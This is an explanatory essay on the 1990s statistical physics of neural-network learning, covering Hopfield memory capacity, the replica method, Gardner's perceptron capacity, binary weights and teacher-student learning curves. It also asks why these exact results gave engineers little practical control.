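# Why the 1990s statistical physics of learning predicted well but gave engineers little control

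## Neural networks as a problem in physics

The statistical physics of learning treats a neural network the way physicists treat a magnet or a gas, as a very large number of simple parts whose joint behaviour a few numbers can describe. Most of the theory dates from between the mid-1980s and about 2000, when physicists calculated how many examples a simple network can store, how fast its errors fall as examples accumulate, and when its performance suddenly improves. Many of their answers were exact, and mathematicians later proved a good share of them. Yet *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019) describes the theory as having had a "rather minor influence" on the people who built networks. Explaining how a theory can be right about a machine and still be of little use to its builders requires looking at the individual results, which share a small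 stock of ideas.

The network that physicists studied most is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. It takes a list of N numbers x₁, …, x_N (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), multiplies each by an adjustable number, its weight, and adds up the results. The output is the sign of the sum:

output = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

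A plus might stand for "cat" and a minus for "dog". The weights define a flat surface that divides the space of possible inputs in two.

Training means adjusting the weights to make the outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and the training error is the fraction of those examples the network still gets wrong. Users care about the generalisation error, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example. The two can differ greatly, because a network with enough weights can fit every training example even if the labels are random, and it will then do no better than chance on a new one. The gap between the two errors therefore depends heavily on the load α, the number of training examples divided by the number of weights.

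### Magnets and memories

Physicists already had a model of many interacting two-valued units, the Ising model of a magnet. It treats each atom as a small arrow, or spin, that points up (+1) or down (−1). Each interacting pair of spins, with values s_i and s_j, adds −J_ij s_i s_j to the energy, so a positive coupling J_ij favours parallel spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. If all couplings are positive, as in iron, the energy is lowest when every spin points the same way.

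Spin glasses are alloys, such as a little iron in gold, in which the couplings between spins are a random mixture of positive and negative. No arrangement of the spins can satisfy all the couplings. For instance, three spins joined by two positive couplings and one negative always leave at least one coupling unsatisfied. Physicists call this frustration, and it produces an energy landscape with an enormous number of separate valleys.

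John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, used the valleys to store patterns. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which every neuron is connected to every other and either fires or stays silent. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield strengthened the connection between two neurons for each pattern in which they agree and weakened it for each pattern in which they differ. Because the connections are the same in both directions, the energy never rises when a neuron updates, and the network eventually settles in a valley. With Hopfield's rule, that valley is usually at or very near a stored pattern, so the network can restore a pattern from a damaged copy.

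The number of patterns a network can store is limited because each one adds noise to the recall of the others. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled 5 random patterns perfectly. With 15, about half came back with fewer than five wrong bits and the rest turned into something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Other researchers had meanwhile proved that the patterns in a network of N neurons are exactly stable only while their number stays below N/(2 ln N). This seemed to conflict with Hopfield's fixed ratio, because N/(2 ln N) shrinks towards zero as a share of N as the network grows.

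Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, settled the matter with the mathematics of spin glasses. They found that up to a load of 0.138 patterns per neuron, each stored pattern has a valley close to it, though not exactly at it. Even at the limit, only about 1.5% of the recalled bits are wrong. Beyond the limit those valleys disappear and the share of wrong bits jumps to one half, the same as random guessing. The proof was therefore correct, but it concerned perfect recall, and Hopfield was right about nearly perfect recall. The jump is a phase transition, a sudden change in a system's behaviour as some quantity passes a threshold, like the freezing of water.

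Many other physicists followed. Conrad Pérez-Vicente, who wrote a doctorate on the model, recalled in Europhysics News' *Nobel prize in physics 2024* (2025) that for a decade it featured in almost every conference on equilibrium statistical mechanics. In 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, who had developed Hopfield's network into one that learns the statistical regularities of its data. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) cited their "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The announcement honours two working methods and does not mention the capacity calculation, although the physicist Marc Mézard, in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), credited that calculation with giving the whole approach "a solid base".

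### Freezing the data and moving the weights

In Hopfield's memory the connection weights stay fixed while the neurons change. To study learning, Elizabeth Gardner instead let the weights change and held the training examples fixed in her calculations of 1987 and 1988, and most later work in the field did the same. The energy E(w) is then the number of training examples the network gets wrong with weights w. Random examples play the role of the random couplings in a spin glass, because each example favours certain weights and different examples favour conflicting ones.

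The central object is the partition function, a weighted count of all possible settings of the weights:

Z = Σ_w e^(−βE(w))

The number β sets how heavily training errors are penalized. At β = 0 every setting contributes equally to Z. As β grows, settings with more errors contribute less, until only those with the fewest contribute noticeably. Differentiating ln Z with respect to β gives other quantities, such as the average number of training errors, which is −d(ln Z)/dβ.

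Nobody can work out this sum by hand for a particular network and dataset, so physicists take the large-system limit, in which the number of weights and the number of examples both go to infinity at a fixed ratio α. Once N is large, ln Z divided by N comes out nearly the same for almost every random dataset. Coin tosses behave similarly: ten tosses often give 30% or 70% heads, while a million almost never stray from 50% by more than a fifth of a percentage point. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, called most theoretical questions about such memories "virtually impossible" to analyse without the limit. Real networks are finite, so simulations are needed to check how large one has to be before the formula fits.

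In the limit, a few numbers, which physicists call order parameters, describe the whole system. For a magnet, the order parameter is the average direction of the spins. For Hopfield's memory, it is the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and about 0 for a state unrelated to the pattern.

Generalisation needs one more ingredient, a true rule for the network to learn. The usual device is the teacher-student model, which Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, describe as the setting where the link between physics and inference is clearest. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. A training procedure then adjusts a second perceptron, the student, using only the inputs and labels. The order parameter is R, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, taken as directions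 in space. Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their two dividing surfaces, so if the inputs favour no direction the generalisation error is

ε = arccos(R)/π

An overlap of 0 gives an error of 50%, an overlap of 0.9 gives about 14%, and an overlap of 1 gives none. The formula is the same for a thousand weights or a billion. Finding the overlap R for a given load requires calculating ln Z.

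Such a model is very different from a photograph classifier. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) compares simple models like this to a bridge made of ice cream sticks, which can give a rough idea of the physics of a real bridge. The comparison seems fair both as a defence of these models and as a warning to expect only a rough idea from them.

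### The replica method

Z depends on the random examples, so a general result requires an average over them. It has to be the average of ln Z, because rare datasets can dominate the average of Z. Suppose Z equals e^N for almost every dataset but e^(3N) for one in every e^N. The average of Z is then about e^(2N), a value that no dataset has, while the average of ln Z is about N, its typical value.

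Averages of logarithms are hard, and the replica method gets around them with an identity. Writing ⟨…⟩ for the average over random data,

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim_(n→0) (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n

This holds because, when n is tiny, Zⁿ is very nearly 1 + n ln Z, so subtracting 1 and dividing by n leaves ln Z. Powers are much easier to average than logarithms, at least when n is a whole number. Z³, for example, is the partition function of three copies of the network, called "replicas", all given the same training examples. Averaging over the examples removes the data from the problem and couples the copies to one another, in a way that depends only on the overlap between each pair. Physicists find the overlaps that dominate when N is large, write the answer as a formula in n, and let n shrink to zero.

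The identity is ordinary mathematics, but the way physicists use it is doubtful. *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022) traces the identity to a letter from the mathematician Frigyes Riesz to G. H. Hardy. Physicists derive the formula for whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3, ... and then apply it near n = 0, although more than one curve can pass through the whole-number points. For instance, adding sin(πn) to ⟨Zⁿ⟩ leaves every whole-number value unchanged but shifts the final answer by π. Physicists also let N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

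The replica method gave an impossible result early on. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied it to a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. They assumed that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, which is called replica symmetry, and got a negative entropy at zero temperature. Entropy here is the logarithm of a number of states, so it cannot be negative. David Thouless, who refereed the paper, suspected the symmetry assumption, and a few years later Giorgio Parisi found the way to drop it. His solution, known as replica symmetry breaking, replaces the single overlap with a range of overlaps. Physically, this means that the landscape has many separate valleys, so two copies with identical data may settle in the same valley or in different ones. Mathematicians have since shown by independent routes that Parisi's scheme is exact in many models, as Charbonneau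 notes, while in many others physicists still presume that it is.

A wrong symmetry assumption sometimes causes only a small error. Like Sherrington and Kirkpatrick, Amit and colleagues assumed replica symmetry and found a negative entropy, but theirs was only −0.0014 per neuron at the capacity limit, compared with −0.16 in the earlier model. They concluded that the true capacity might be slightly higher than 0.138 and that little else would change.

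### Typical data and worst-case data

Computer scientists in the 1980s were building a different theory of learning. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, "probably approximately correct" learning, is a worst-case analysis, because its guarantees must hold for any distribution of examples. Physicists analyzed the typical case instead. They assumed a distribution, usually a completely random one, and calculated what happens for nearly all datasets drawn from it.

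Hopfield's memory model recalls random patterns far more reliably than it recalls some specially chosen ones. A network of 1,000 neurons can hold nearly 138 random patterns with few errors. But it can fail with only three patterns, A, B and C, if they agree at almost every neuron and A differs from both B and C at a few. At those few neurons, the combined influence of B and C outweighs that of A, so a network that starts in pattern A moves away from it and loses exactly the bits that distinguish A from the other two. Exact recall therefore can't be guaranteed for every set of three patterns, however large the network.

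An engineer might reasonably want either a worst-case bound or a typical-case result. The bound always holds, but it may be too loose to help choose between two designs. The typical-case result gives an actual number and can reveal sudden transitions that a general bound misses, provided the data resemble the assumed distribution. Photographs of faces look more like A, B and C than like coin tosses. Hopfield recognized this problem and argued that a nervous system that preprocessed its signals for efficient storage would produce patterns that look random. That is plausible for a well-designed code, but it requires someone to design that code first.

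### Prediction, explanation and levers

Praise for a theory often runs together three achievements that engineers have good reason to keep apart.

It is possible to predict a quantity without knowing what determines it. A maintenance crew with ten years of records can correctly predict that a certain pump bearing will last about 8,000 hours without knowing what wears it out.

A correct explanation does not always give control. A transformer hums at 100 hertz because the mains current goes through fifty cycles a second and the iron core changes length slightly twice in each cycle. Knowing this does not let the transformer's owner change the pitch, because the owner does not control the mains.

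The third achievement is to identify a lever, meaning a setting that practitioners can change and whose effect the theory predicts. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so a 100-metre bridge deck that faces a 40-degree temperature range needs about 5 centimetres of free space at its joints. The designer can therefore set the gap before construction begins.

For each result in the statistical physics of learning, we can ask what the physicists predicted and whether they were right, whether they also explained it, what a practitioner could have set differently because of it, and whether anyone did. The exact theory of the Hopfield network's memory capacity both predicted and explained the limit. It also gave practitioners some control, since anyone who wants to store 1,000 random patterns now knows to use at least about 7,250 neurons. But Hopfield's own simulations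 had given nearly the same rule three years earlier, at 0.15 patterns per neuron compared with the theory's 0.138.

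## How many random examples a perceptron can store

The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron comes from Hopfield's particular rule for setting the connections, and a better rule might store more. In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist in Edinburgh, asked how many random patterns a network could store with the best possible connections, regardless of how they were found. If the connection from one neuron to another may differ from the connection back, each neuron can be treated separately. Each is a perceptron that takes the other neurons' values as inputs and must output its own value in the stored pattern, which for random patterns is a random label. The network's limit is therefore the storage capacity of a single perceptron, the largest load α at which it can still fit randomly labelled examples.

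### Gardner's shrinking volume

Doubling every weight leaves a perceptron's outputs unchanged, so Gardner fixed the length of the weight vector by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to N. The possible perceptrons then form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. She took p = αN random inputs, each a list of N values of +1 or −1, and gave each a label y of +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. A weight vector stores an example with margin κ if

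y(w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N)/√N ≥ κ

The left side is the distance from the example to the dividing surface, with a minus sign if the example lies on the wrong side. At κ = 0 the perceptron only has to get the label right. With a positive margin κ, the label stays right even if the input is slightly damaged. If the weight vector is chosen without looking at the examples, the distance follows a standard normal distribution across examples. Setting κ = 1 is therefore quite strict, because every example must lie on the correct side by at least one standard deviation.

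Gardner then asked what fraction V of the sphere stores all p examples. At zero margin, the average of V over datasets is exactly 2^(−p), because any given weight vector has a one-half chance of getting each random label right. A few datasets with unusually easy labels keep this average above zero however large p is, so it can't be used to find the capacity. Gardner needed the typical volume, so she used the replica method to average ln V.

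The order parameter in her calculation is q, the overlap between two weight vectors that both store every example. With no examples, q is 0 because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. As the load grows, the region of solutions shrinks and q rises. At capacity q reaches 1, because the solutions have converged on a single direction. Replica symmetry holds here because the average of two solutions, rescaled to the required length, is another solution, so the solutions form one connected region.

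The condition q = 1 gives Gardner's formula for the capacity, in which Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of a standard normal variable:

1/α = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)

*Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (Clark and Sompolinsky, 2024) reaches the same formula in a few lines without replicas. At capacity, the weight vector is a sum of the labelled examples, each multiplied by a strength that is zero or positive. If the other examples alone had shaped the weights, a given example would lie at a random distance z from the dividing surface. If z is at least κ, the example's strength is zero. Otherwise, its strength has to make up the shortfall, κ − z. The squared strengths determine the length of the weight vector, which is fixed, so α times the average squared shortfall must equal 1. Calculating that average gives the right-hand side of the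 formula. The argument wrongly treats the strengths as independent of the data, but the paper shows that a symmetry of the problem guarantees the correct capacity anyway.

At κ = 0 the formula reduces to 1/α = 1/2, so the capacity is 2 examples per weight. At κ = 1 the right-hand side is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, and the capacity falls to about 0.52. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can therefore store about 2,000 random examples if it only has to classify them correctly, and about 520 if it has to keep them all at least one standard deviation from the dividing surface.

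### Cover's count

The zero-margin answer was already more than twenty years old. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, had found it by counting. Write C(p, N) for the number of labellings of p given inputs that a perceptron with N weights can produce, out of the 2^p possible ones. Now add one more input. Every labelling in the count extends in at least one way, because the weights that produce it also give the new input some label. It extends in both ways exactly when one of its dividing surfaces can pass through the new input, since tilting that surface slightly then flips the new label and no other. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one weight, so

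C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, so the share of labellings that the perceptron can fit equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At p = 2N that probability is exactly one half. For example, two weights can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four inputs. The threshold at p = 2N is sharper in larger perceptrons. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200.

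Cover's result is in some ways stronger than Gardner's. It is exact for a perceptron of any size, and only the labels need to be random. The inputs could be photographs, as long as any N of them are linearly independent. The result also confirmed a figure that two engineers, Koford and Brown, had found by experiment, much as Hopfield's simulations preceded the theory of his network.

Gardner's method could solve problems that the count could not, such as finding the capacity at every margin. Gardner (1987) also applied it to correlated patterns, such as those in which most neurons are silent, and found that the capacity rises with the correlation. In 1988 she and Bernard Derrida calculated the fewest errors an overloaded perceptron can make, and studied perceptrons whose weights can take only certain values.

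### Weights of plus or minus one

Gardner's weights are real numbers and in principle need infinite precision. Hardware would be simpler if each weight were +1 or −1, stored in a single bit. Such a perceptron has only 2^N settings, each of which fits p random labels with probability 2^(−p). Once p exceeds N, the expected number of successful settings is below one, so the capacity cannot be more than 1. Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation gave 4/π, or about 1.27, which is above this limit, and they recognised that replica symmetry had to fail.

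With real-valued weights, solutions disappear when the region containing them shrinks to a point, so q = 1 marks the capacity. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) shows why this criterion fails for two-valued weights. Two-valued weight vectors are the corners of a hypercube, and the last few corners that solve the problem can still be far apart. In the replica-symmetric calculation, the entropy of the set of solutions reaches zero at a load of 0.83, where the overlap q is only 0.56. Increasing the load until q reaches 1 makes the entropy negative, the same impossible result that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick got for their spin glass.

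To fix this, they used one step of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking, with just two overlaps, one within valleys and one between them. The overlap within a valley came out as exactly 1, so each valley is practically a single setting of the weights. In this solution the capacity is 0.83, the load at which the entropy vanishes. The symmetric calculation also gave this number, but symmetry breaking was needed to justify treating it as the capacity.

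Krauth and Mézard also made a rough check of their value. For real-valued weights, the volume of solutions falls to a fraction 2^(−N) of the sphere at a load of about 0.85. A hypercube has 2^N corners, so about one corner should still lie within that volume. Simulations of small networks gave 0.75 ± 0.05, which they called marginally compatible with their value. They wrote that their solution "might be exact" and asked for more work to check it.

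### From prediction to theorem

Convexity made the real-valued case fairly tractable. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for zero and positive margins in 2003. Stojnic's *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gave a shorter proof by comparing the table of random examples with a simpler random problem involving only two random vectors.

The two-valued case took much longer. In the late 1990s Kim and Roche, and separately Michel Talagrand, could prove only that the capacity stays some small distance away from both 0 and 1. Talagrand also confirmed the replica-symmetric formula for the number of solutions at low loads. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) explains why higher loads were harder. The solutions for any one dataset lean towards a common direction, which changes from dataset to dataset. Rare datasets with an extreme lean have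 so many solutions that they dominate the average count and keep it from falling below one until the load reaches 1.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, got around this by fixing an estimate of the common direction before counting solutions. They proved that the capacity is at least Krauth and Mézard's value, provided that a certain function of one variable has its maximum where numerical calculations indicate. Huang proved that the capacity is at most that value, under a similar condition on a function of two variables.

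*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every number it handles. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The capacity at zero margin lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, which proves Krauth and Mézard right after 37 years. For other margins, the proof of the two-valued capacity is still conditional, because Huang's upper bound depends on further numerical conditions that change with the margin.

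### Using the number

Gardner's capacity gave designers of associative memories a benchmark, and Hopfield's rule reaches only about 7% of it. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, pointed out that existing algorithms, including the perceptron learning procedure Rosenblatt published in 1962, could reach the limit for real-valued weights. A designer could therefore replace Hopfield's rule and store up to fourteen times as many patterns, though a memory near the limit has little tolerance for damaged patterns. This was useful for design, but only to people who wanted to build that kind of memory.

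The two-valued result also bears on a more common decision, how precisely to store each weight. Going from one bit to unlimited precision raises the capacity only from 0.83 to 2 examples per weight. A perceptron with one-bit weights can therefore store 0.83 labels per bit of memory, while one with 32-bit weights can store at most 2/32, or about 0.06. If memory is scarce, using many low-precision weights looks much better than using a few high-precision ones.

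The capacity calculation shows that good weight settings exist, but it gives no procedure for finding them. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that almost every solution of the two-valued problem is isolated, meaning that any other solution differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of all the weights. A search that changes a few weights at a time can pass close to such a solution with little sign that it is near. In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and colleagues found rare dense clusters of solutions that simple learning procedures can reach. But the solutions that the capacity calculation describes are mostly not the ones an algorithm finds.

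In ordinary classification, the labels are not random. If a perceptron could have produced them, another can fit them at any load, even far above 2. The engineer then cannot use the capacity to work out how many weights the task needs or whether a perceptron suits it. The capacity does help in judging a good training score. If a perceptron with 1,000 weights fits 1,800 examples perfectly, that is no evidence of structure in the labels, because it would almost certainly have fitted random labels too. If it fits 2,200, the labels almost certainly have some structure. Engineers usually use a more direct check and measure the error on examples set aside from training.

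Capacity also doesn't determine how a perceptron will classify new examples. Cover called a new input ambiguous if two perceptrons that both fit the training examples can disagree about it. He calculated that when the labels are random but a perceptron can fit them, nearly every new input is ambiguous up to a load of 2. At a higher load α, the ambiguous share in large perceptrons is 1/(α − 1), which is one half at a load of 3 and 10% at a load of 11. He concluded that the common belief that a "large number" of training patterns determines the response to a new one is misleading for random labels. He also noted that he had left out the tendency of real patterns to cluster by category, which is much of what makes real classification possible. A perceptron learning a rule from a teacher behaves quite differently, and its error can be calculated.

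### Random labels and deep networks

Statisticians had meanwhile turned the ability to fit random labels into a guarantee about new examples. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best network of a given kind can match random labels on a set of inputs. For large systems, it is an upper limit on the gap between generalisation error and training error. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) showed that physicists had been calculating the same thing under another name. If the smallest achievable training error on random labels is ε, the complexity is 1 − 2ε. Below capacity, ε is 0 and the complexity is 1, so the bound allows any generalisation error. Far above capacity, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√α. The paper also compared the bound with the teacher-student model and found that it does not capture the typical behaviour, because it also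 covers cases where there is no rule to learn.

The question of how many random examples a network can store came up again in 2016, when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary deep networks on standard image collections with random labels. One network with about 1.6 million weights learned random labels for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. On new images it did no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, and classified between 86% and 89% of new ones correctly. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Networks could also memorise the training examples when the images were replaced with random noise, and the usual techniques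 for discouraging memorisation did little to prevent it.

Anyone who knew Gardner's work might have expected the memorisation, since 50,000 examples for 1.6 million weights is a load of only about 0.03. Her formula does not apply to deep networks, but 0.03 is a very small load. The good performance with true labels was harder to explain. The network and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so no measure of capacity that ignores the labels could explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Rademacher-type guarantees were correct for these networks but were not useful.

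Researchers have since put capacity to more practical use in language models, where memorisation is a concern because training text may be private or under copyright. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and measured how many bits each model retained. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as the dataset grew. As in the perceptron, extra precision added little capacity. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

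Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text and used the capacity to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a passage had been in the training data. The prediction depends on the size of the dataset relative to the capacity, and a developer controls both. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to memorise most of the text. They concluded that most current models train on too much data for anyone to identify an average passage reliably. A passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data may still be identifiable, because a model can use much more of its capacity on it.

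## Learning curves and sudden generalisation

Gardner's capacity calculation used random labels, which leave a perceptron nothing to learn beyond the examples. In a 1989 paper, Gardner and Derrida used labels from a teacher perceptron instead, so that solutions exist at any load. As examples accumulate, the region of solutions shrinks around the teacher, and a student chosen from that region makes fewer mistakes on new inputs. A plot of the generalisation error against the load is a learning curve. The error is arccos(R)/π, where R is the overlap between student and teacher, so the curve can be calculated by finding R at each load.

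### Learning at high temperature

The full calculation needs the replica method, but Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) introduced a simpler limit that keeps the main effects in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*. Biehl (2021) works through two examples of this limit in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*.

In the high-temperature limit, the penalty for each training error, β, is close to zero, and the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/β to compensate. The learning curve then depends only on a = αβ, which is the load α divided by the temperature 1/β. With so many examples, the fraction that a student gets wrong in training is almost equal to its generalisation error. The average of ln Z also equals the logarithm of the average of Z, so the calculation doesn't need replicas.

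Let e^(N s(R)) be the number of students with overlap R, or their volume if the weights are continuous. Each of them makes about αN·arccos(R)/π training errors, so together they contribute e^(−N f(R)) to Z, where

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

When N is large, the students with the smallest f outweigh all the others. The error term favours students close to the teacher, while the entropy s(R) favours overlaps that many students share.

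With continuous weights, the students at overlap R form a sphere around the teacher's direction, with a radius proportional to √(1 − R²). Its volume grows roughly as the Nth power of the radius, so s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²) and

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − ½ ln(1 − R²)

The derivative is zero when R/√(1 − R²) = a/π, which gives

R = a/√(π² + a²)

The error falls smoothly, from 40% at a = 1 to 9.7% at a = 10 and 1.0% at a = 100. For large a it is close to 1/a, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error.

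### A jump to perfect learning

Suppose instead that the teacher and the student both have weights of +1 or −1. An overlap of R then means that they agree on a fraction c = (1 + R)/2 of their weights, and counting the ways to choose those weights gives the binary entropy:

s(R) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

Perfect learning, R = 1, has f = 0, because the error is zero and only one student has that overlap. But f can have another valley at a smaller overlap. Setting its derivative to zero gives

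a = (π/2)√(1 − R²) ln((1 + R)/(1 − R))

The right-hand side is zero at R = 0 and R = 1, and peaks at 2.08 when R is about 0.83. The equation therefore has two solutions for any a below 2.08. The smaller R is the bottom of the valley, and the larger is the top of a ridge between the valley and perfect learning.

While a is small, f is negative in the valley, so poor students dominate. The floor of the valley rises with a, reaching zero at about a = 1.70, where R is 0.58. At that point the error of the dominant students drops abruptly from 30% to zero. The poor state survives as a local minimum until a = 2.08, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Training can get stuck there for a long time. Biehl notes that simulations show the matching hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on whether the load has been rising or falling.

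The jump happens because a student with two-valued weights cannot be only slightly wrong. With 1,000 weights, a student that differs from the teacher in a single weight gets 2% of new inputs wrong, so it has less than one chance in a billion of fitting 1,500 examples. Continuous weights can differ from the teacher's by any amount, however small, so some wrong students always fit all the examples.

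### Learning without training errors

At zero temperature, the student must fit every example. Gardner and Derrida, and then Géza Györgyi in 1990, used the replica method to find that the jump remains for two-valued weights. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues put the jump at a load of 1.249.

The threshold of 1.249 examples per weight is close to the lowest possible. A teacher with N two-valued weights has 2^N possible settings, so identifying it takes N bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no method can succeed with fewer than N examples. A label supplies less than one bit when earlier examples make it partly predictable, and at this threshold the average is about 0.8 bits per label.

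Physicists checked such results by simulation. In *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, Meir and Fontanari (1992) found that their replica calculations for discrete weights agreed with Monte Carlo runs. For small perceptrons, computers could also test every possible student. According to Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, exhaustive searches with up to 32 weights fitted the predicted jump.

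With continuous weights there is no jump, but the choice of training procedure matters. The simplest procedure is Hebbian learning, which applies Hopfield's rule to a single perceptron by multiplying each example by its label and adding up the results. Each example pushes the student towards the teacher by √(2/π) on average, and also pushes it in a random direction. The pushes towards the teacher add up in proportion to the number of examples, while the random ones grow only as the square root of that number. The overlap is therefore R = √(2α/(2α + π)), and at large loads the error is about 0.40/√α.

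A student that fits all the examples does much better. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, by Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, lists the error constants for three such students. Gibbs learning picks at random one of the perceptrons that fit all the examples. The maximum-margin perceptron is the one whose dividing surface lies farthest from the nearest example. Bayes-optimal learning takes a majority vote of all of them, and no procedure can have a lower average error.

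| Procedure | Error at large load α | Examples per weight for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 0.40/√α | about 1,590 |
| Gibbs | 0.625/α | 63 |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005/α | 50 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.442/α | 44 |

Voting helps because averaging many solutions cancels the parts in which they differ. As far as the examples show, the teacher could be any of the solutions, so two random solutions have the same overlap, R, as a random solution and the teacher. Averaging raises the overlap with the teacher from R to √R. When R is close to 1, this halves the overlap's distance from 1 and divides the error by √2, which reduces 0.625 to 0.442.

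Training a large committee of perceptrons is slow, so Buhot and colleagues derived a cost function whose minimum is a single perceptron with the same optimal error. Their simulations, extrapolated to infinite size, agreed with the theory. Engineers could have used this procedure, but the right cost function depends on the load, and its derivation assumes random inputs and a teacher that is itself a perceptron. The gain over the maximum-margin perceptron, which doesn't require knowing the load or making these assumptions, is only about 12%.

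### Guarantees for any distribution

Computer scientists had their own account of learning curves, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970. The VC dimension d of a family of networks is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A perceptron with N weights has d = N, by Cover's count. If the family contains the true rule, any member that fits m examples has an error of at most about d/m, up to logarithmic factors. If it doesn't, the error can exceed the best achievable by about √(d/m). These VC bounds hold for every distribution of inputs and every target, and no bound that general can be much tighter.

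For a perceptron with continuous weights, the error falls roughly as N/m in both theories, and the physicists' calculation also gives the constant. For two-valued weights, the theories give very different results. Under the simplest general bound for a finite number M of candidates, any candidate that fits m examples has an error below ln(M/δ)/m, with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 two-valued weights and 99% confidence, that is about 698/m. The smallest possible error above zero is about 2%, so the bound guarantees perfect learning only after about 34,700 examples, whereas the typical-case threshold is about 1,250. The gap widens in larger perceptrons, because the number of examples the bound requires grows as N^(3/2), while the threshold grows only as N.

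Haussler and colleagues traced much of the looseness in the standard bound to one step. To show that no student with an error above 10% fits all the examples, for instance, the standard argument treats every such student as if its error were exactly 10%. Most students have an error near 50%, and a few examples rule them out. Haussler and colleagues instead grouped the students by their error ε, multiplied the number in each group by the chance (1 − ε)^m of fitting all m examples, and added up the results. For two-valued weights and inputs that favour no direction, this gives a rigorous guarantee of perfect learning above a load of 1.448.

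That threshold was already known. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) had proved the jump for a load of 2.08, and Lyuu and Rivin had lowered the figure to 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. Haussler and colleagues added a bound on the whole curve and a method that applies to other finite families. The gap between 1.448 and 1.249 remains because rare datasets again dominate an average, in this case the average number of wrong students that survive.

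In other cases, the shell method can improve on the general bounds by much more. Consider rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on some list is present, with a million possible features, each present in half of all inputs. If the true rule always answers "yes", each example eliminates about half of the features still on the student's list. About 20 examples are then enough, while the general bounds require on the order of a million. If the true rule always answers "no", the error falls gradually instead. The speed of learning can therefore depend on which rule in the family is true, which a VC bound cannot show.

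The tighter curves require the user to know the distribution of inputs. Haussler and colleagues acknowledged this, and also noted that neural networks trained on handwritten characters sometimes generalised well with considerably fewer examples than weights, where the VC bounds do not rule out any level of error.

### Enough data and a fast enough algorithm

Barbier and colleagues eventually proved that the replica formulas are exact for a broad family of teacher-student models, including the perceptron with two-valued weights. The thresholds in these formulas describe what can be determined from the data. Above 1.249 examples per weight, only the teacher fits all the examples, but finding it by checking all 2^N possible settings of the N weights is infeasible unless N is small.

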